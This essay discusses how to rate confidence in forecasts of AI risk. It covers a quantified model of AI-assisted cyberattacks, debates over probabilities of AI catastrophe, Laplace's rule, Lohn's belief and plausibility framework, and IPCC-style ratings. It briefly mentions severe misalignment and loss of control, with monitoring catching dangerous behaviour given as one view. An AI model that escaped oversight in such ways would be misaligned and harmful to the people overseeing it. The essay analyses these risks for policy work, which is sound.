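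Anthropic's risk report expresses its own chain of estimates in words. The company considers it "very unlikely" that it has missed severe misalignment that appears in most situations, and thinks catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report also assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. Estimates expressed in words are hard to combine. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another takes it to mean 0.05%, their results will differ by a factor of 100.

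### A quantified model of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went further and put numbers on nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each type, they estimate

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, each calculated assuming the previous step succeeded. Because all the factors multiply, small increases in each can produce a large increase in expected damage. If AI increased the four factors by 50%, 20%, 50% and 30%, the expected damage would be 3.5 times as high.

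For attacks without AI, Murray and colleagues based their numbers on past incidents, industry reports and expert reviews. To estimate the effect of AI, they asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if an AI system could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that the nuclear industry also relies on structured expert judgment. But the nine experts covered only one type of attack, in which criminals lock a small company's data and demand a ransom. For the other eight types, a language model simulated five experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

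For attackers using the best AI available in October 2025, the model predicted more damage than without AI for seven of the nine types of attack, and less for government espionage and ransom attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think the decreases are partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages even where they expected little change. For the one type that human experts also assessed, their estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times higher than those of the simulated experts.

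Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and leave out how defenders might respond, which fixes two of the missing steps in advance. But readers can see and change every assumption, which they can't do with a single overall probability.

Users can enter a capability forecast directly into this model by choosing which benchmark tasks the AI can solve. However, once AI can solve every task on the benchmark, further progress no longer changes the model's prediction. The best score on Cybench was 55% when Murray and colleagues set their "current" level, and it had reached 82% by the end of 2025.

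New kinds of attack are a deeper problem because their historical frequency is zero, and multiplying zero by any effect of AI still gives zero. Someone would have to estimate their frequency from scratch, and a catastrophic attack would probably be of a new kind.

### How climate impact models differ

Climate impact models also turn a physical forecast into an estimate of harm, but they can often use observations of the harm itself. To estimate deaths from heat, researchers can compare death records from hot and mild days in many cities. For crops, they can warm a test plot and measure the yield. They still have to extrapolate to temperatures that a place has never had, and to guess how people will adapt. But a human attacker or a misaligned AI system, unlike the weather, might look for weaknesses in a city's defenses.

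In the cyberattack model, the relation between benchmark scores and damage comes almost entirely from judgment. Murray and colleagues would prefer controlled experiments that compare attacks with and without AI assistance. Such experiments are expensive, and no one could run a realistic one on government espionage. They would also cover only existing AI systems, so forecasts for more capable ones would still need extrapolation.

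Records of real attacks may become less useful for this comparison. Jackson and colleagues expect that as criminals adopt AI, attacks made without it will become hard to identify, and incident databases rarely record whether AI played a part. Researchers may then have to measure the difference AI makes by recruiting volunteers and giving only some of them access to it.

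## How should confidence in trend-based risk claims be rated?

Governments have to make decisions about AI with much better evidence on capability than on harm. People who follow the same trends disagree about whether those decisions should consider a probability of catastrophe at all.

### The case against catastrophe probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by counting past cases, calculating from a theory, or asking for trust in their judgment. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

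An insurer can estimate a driver's accident risk from records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

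Narayanan and Kapoor give asteroid impacts as an example of a risk that can be successfully calculated from theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the relation between energy and frequency to sizes nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor accept extrapolation in this case because an impact is a purely physical event, while AI risk also depends on what people invent and how governments respond.

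That leaves judgment. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, and few changed their minds.

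Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that track records can show which forecasters to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, but they calculate that detecting the error would take about 100 million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

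These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would mostly cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. A large tournament could include that many, but it still couldn't show that skill at forecasting rare floods or coups carries over to AI, so this part of their objection stands.

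Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's hunch is a poor one. They therefore put the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions with serious drawbacks, such as limits on releasing AI models that anyone can download. But they support policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they consider forecasts of benchmark scores and economic effects useful.

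A reader replied below the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also state that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about catastrophe. They promised to defend this claim in a later essay, but they would need the kind of evidence they find missing from the opposing case.

The blog Planned Obsolescence takes existential risk far more seriously, but a 2026 post there accepts much of their argument. It compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence so that people with different biases can accept the verdict. The post warns that letting officials act on looser standards would more likely lead to vaccine bans than careful AI rules. The drawback is that scientific consensus can form slowly. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about 80 years before scientists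 reached anything like a consensus. The post expects AI to allow much less time, but also expects researchers to learn faster because they can test each new model.

### How much is a long record worth?

Defenders of extrapolation think skeptics apply a double standard by demanding a theory of why a trend should continue without offering one for why it should stop. Sarma and colleagues describe a camp that sees no principled reason for scaling laws to fail at any particular scale. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch the slope of METR's time-horizon curve more than its latest point. Whether the best horizon was 12 or 16 hours in early 2026 matters little if horizons keep doubling, and Fox saw little evidence that the doubling would stop.

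A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of what a record is worth to someone who knows nothing else. After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next k attempts all succeed is

(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude in model size. Counting each tenfold increase as one success, the chance that they hold for a seventh is 7/8, or 88%, and the chance that they hold for all of the next four, a 10,000-fold increase, is 7/11, or 64%. Someone therefore needs a specific reason to expect the laws to fail at the next tenfold increase, but much less of a reason to doubt that they will hold at 10,000 times the size.

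Spending on computing power can't grow faster than the available money forever, so a forecaster who knows the companies' finances should think the compute trend is less likely to continue than Laplace's rule implies. The rule also overestimates the chance that a trend will continue if people discuss it only because it has survived.

Catastrophe has no record at all, so n is zero and the formula gives a 50% chance that the next attempt succeeds. The IPCC's guidance forbids authors to use the corresponding term, "about as likely as not", to express ignorance. The argument from repeated success works for loss and time horizons, which have a record, but it doesn't support a numerical estimate for catastrophe. Fox uses it only for capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of capability milestones, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

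### Acting on low confidence

A third group thinks that governments can take a risk seriously without a reliable probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains why a single number is a bad summary of what an expert knows. Imagine a die with three visible sides, of which one has a star and two are blank. The other three sides are hidden. Three reasonable questions have different answers:

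- How strong is the evidence that a star will come up? One side in six certainly has a star, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this belief.
- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Only two sides are certainly blank, so the answer is 4/6. This is plausibility.
- What is the probability of a star? Judging by the visible sides, it is 1/3.

The difference between belief and plausibility is ignorance, which here is 3/6. If C is the strength of the evidence for an outcome and N the strength of the evidence against it, Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N). Two experts can then give the same probability for very different reasons:

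| Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 0.997 |

The first expert has finished investigating, so new research should change their estimate little. The second has hardly any evidence, so one good experiment could change theirs a lot.

Ignorance also affects how to combine opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, Lohn calculates a combined belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. If they are certain that everything else leads to safety, a standard rule puts both belief and plausibility at only 4.2%. Surveys that collect only a probability don't distinguish these cases, so Lohn wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. He thinks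 the resulting plausibility could be alarming enough to justify stronger policy.

The weakness of this approach is that it treats any risk nobody has investigated as highly plausible. Someone could keep inventing disasters, and each would have a plausibility near 1 until a researcher found evidence against it. Lohn also concedes that experts would still be assigning numbers to things they can't know.

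Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AI forecasts the way defense planners treat a possible crisis over Taiwan. The planners prepare for it without agreeing on its probability. They look for scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and lack preparation. Sarma and colleagues also give the main objection, that the threat of catastrophe can be used to defend almost any level of spending. The harm from a premature rule is easy to overlook, because nobody can count the research it prevented.

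A simple calculation shows when a decision depends on the exact probability. If a policy costs c and removes a fraction r of the chance of a disaster that would cost L, it is worthwhile when that chance is above c/(rL). The figures below are invented and set L at $10 trillion:

| Policy | Cost | Reduction in the chance | Worthwhile if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing of new models | $100 million | 10% | 0.01% |
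| Strict security rules for AI companies | $100 billion | 50% | 2% |
| A long halt to AI development | $2 trillion | 80% | 25% |

People whose estimates range from 0.1% to 10% can agree to fund the testing and reject the halt, so their disagreement affects only the decision on the security rules.

But if the disaster is extinction, L is much larger. If it is 100 times larger, the threshold for the halt falls to 0.25%, and the same people would now disagree about the halt instead. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however small the chance that God exists. Low confidence therefore justifies cheap measures that are useful in most futures. It can't settle whether to halt, which depends on the probability, the value people put on humanity's future, and whether the halt would work.

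### How official assessments word their findings

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states its trend-based findings as conditionals. For example, it projects that if capabilities keep improving at the current rate, AI systems will be able to complete well-defined software tasks that take people several days by 2030. It calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and warns that they may break down beyond the amounts of compute and data developers have tried.

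For progress up to 2030 it uses four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a historical parallel:

| Scenario | Parallel |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Airliner speeds, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then leveled off at about 500 knots |
| Progress slows | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Moore's law, which held for five decades |
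| Progress accelerates | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The report treats all four as plausible and finds little consensus about which is most likely. It also describes loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity. Some experts it cites consider extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

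These statements are honest but carry no confidence level, so a reader can't tell whether "plausible" means 5% or 50%, or whether the case for a stall is better founded than the case for acceleration. The report focuses narrowly on emerging risks, partly to complement the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A common confidence scale would make their findings easier to compare.

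Sarma and colleagues do grade the evidence behind forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people:

| Signal | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | High |
| Investment in AI | High |
| The shift of forecasts toward earlier dates | High |
| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low |
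| Forecasts of economic effects | Low |

The review's ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a date. A "high" for training compute is therefore weaker than high confidence in the IPCC's sense. The "high" for earlier forecasts seems generous, because the review itself notes that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors similar.

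They conclude that governments should treat specific predicted years as uncertain and prepare for a range of futures. Different policies should also respond to different evidence. Security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait until there are measurable effects on jobs, provided that governments have already built the programs.

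### Four claims on the IPCC's scale

The IPCC rates evidence and agreement before it rates confidence, and assessors can also do this for individual AI claims. The ratings below are judgments, and another assessor might reasonably rate some claims one level higher or lower.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss falls if a developer uses ten times the compute of the largest run so far | Robust | High | High | Very likely |
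| The longest time horizon on checkable software tasks at least doubles within a year | Medium | High | Medium | Likely |
| AI largely automates AI research by the end of 2028 | Medium | Low | Low | None assigned |
| A catastrophe follows within ten years | Limited | Low | None assigned | None assigned |

**Loss.** The claim assumes that the developer has enough new text and divides the compute sensibly between model size and data. Researchers have checked such forecasts over larger gaps in compute and can partly explain the pattern. The rival fits to the Chinchilla data both predict that loss will fall for a model with ten times Chinchilla's compute, one by 0.067 and the other by 0.053. Confidence falls short of very high because no tested theory shows where the law stops holding.

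Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecasting errors can turn the time-horizon trend into a probability, using the earlier guess about the size of yearly shocks. The chance of at least one doubling within a year is about 74% if the underlying doubling time is 7 months, and about 98% if it is 3.6 months. If the squared errors are twice as large, as they were for real technologies, these figures fall to 67% and 93%. All four fit the IPCC's "likely" range of 66% to 100%.

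Confidence is only medium because most of the evidence comes from one organization's tasks, which keep becoming too easy for the best models, and nobody has a tested explanation for the growth.

**Automated research.** Several models and METR's study of Anthropic bear on this claim, but their results conflict. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace human researchers in 2027, while METR's simpler model gives 2032 as its median date for more than 99% automation. Rating the claim "about as likely as not" because 2028 lies between these dates would mostly reflect ignorance.

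The wording of a claim could matter as much as the evidence for it. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, AI researchers gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. A claim that AI "largely automates" research could mean half of all research tasks or nearly all of them. Past forecasts give little reason for confidence, since an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines found that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

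**Catastrophe.** This claim is conditional on the previous one, so doubts about the date don't count against it. The evidence is limited because nobody has measured most of the steps from a capable system to a catastrophe. Agreement is also low, so under the IPCC's rules the claim should not be assigned a confidence level.

More data about today's systems may not produce much agreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and 87 optimistic ones. The two sides rarely differed about current facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree on the current state of the technology but disagree about how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are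 not a representative sample of experts, but the pattern suggests that testing causal claims would help settle the disagreement more than another year of benchmark scores would.

The claim also leaves out what people do about the risk. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasted AI with climate change, where researchers can compare policies against a world without efforts to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. A probability of catastrophe therefore means little unless the forecaster states which safeguards it assumes.

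### Reassuring claims need evidence too

Declining to assign a likelihood to catastrophe does not mean that it is unlikely. The claim that automated AI research will not lead to a catastrophe gets the same rating as the claim that it will, because both depend on the same missing measurements and the same experts disagree about both. Similarly, in 2013, the lack of a model that could predict an Antarctic collapse was no reason to expect the ice sheet to stay stable.

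A trend can understate risk as well as overstate it. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but only for current technology. AI has caused no global catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, but even if the risk had been 50% a year, there would have been a 6% chance of that. A clean record this short can rule out only enormous risks, and it covers systems much weaker than the ones people worry about.

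Reassuring claims about capability can also go out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence from before December 2025, lists multi-day projects among the things most experts agreed AI could not carry out independently. By November 2026, METR put the best models' time horizon at about a work week. The earlier statement may still hold for projects with vague goals, but for software it was wrong within a year. The report also found that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control. That finding described the systems of 2025 and needs to be checked again for each new generation.

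Two people can reasonably assign different probabilities to catastrophe and be equally confident in them. One may think it improbable because it requires several things to go wrong, while the other may think it probable because capable systems are hard to control. Neither can claim high confidence without evidence about the steps that would lead to catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of evidence concerns who must justify the use of state power. It may be a good principle, but it is not evidence that AI is safe. A company that releases a powerful system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and its assurance that the safeguards will hold is a forecast too. A regulator that refuses to act on an untested model of how AI could cause a catastrophe should be equally reluctant to accept an untested model of how the safeguards would prevent one.
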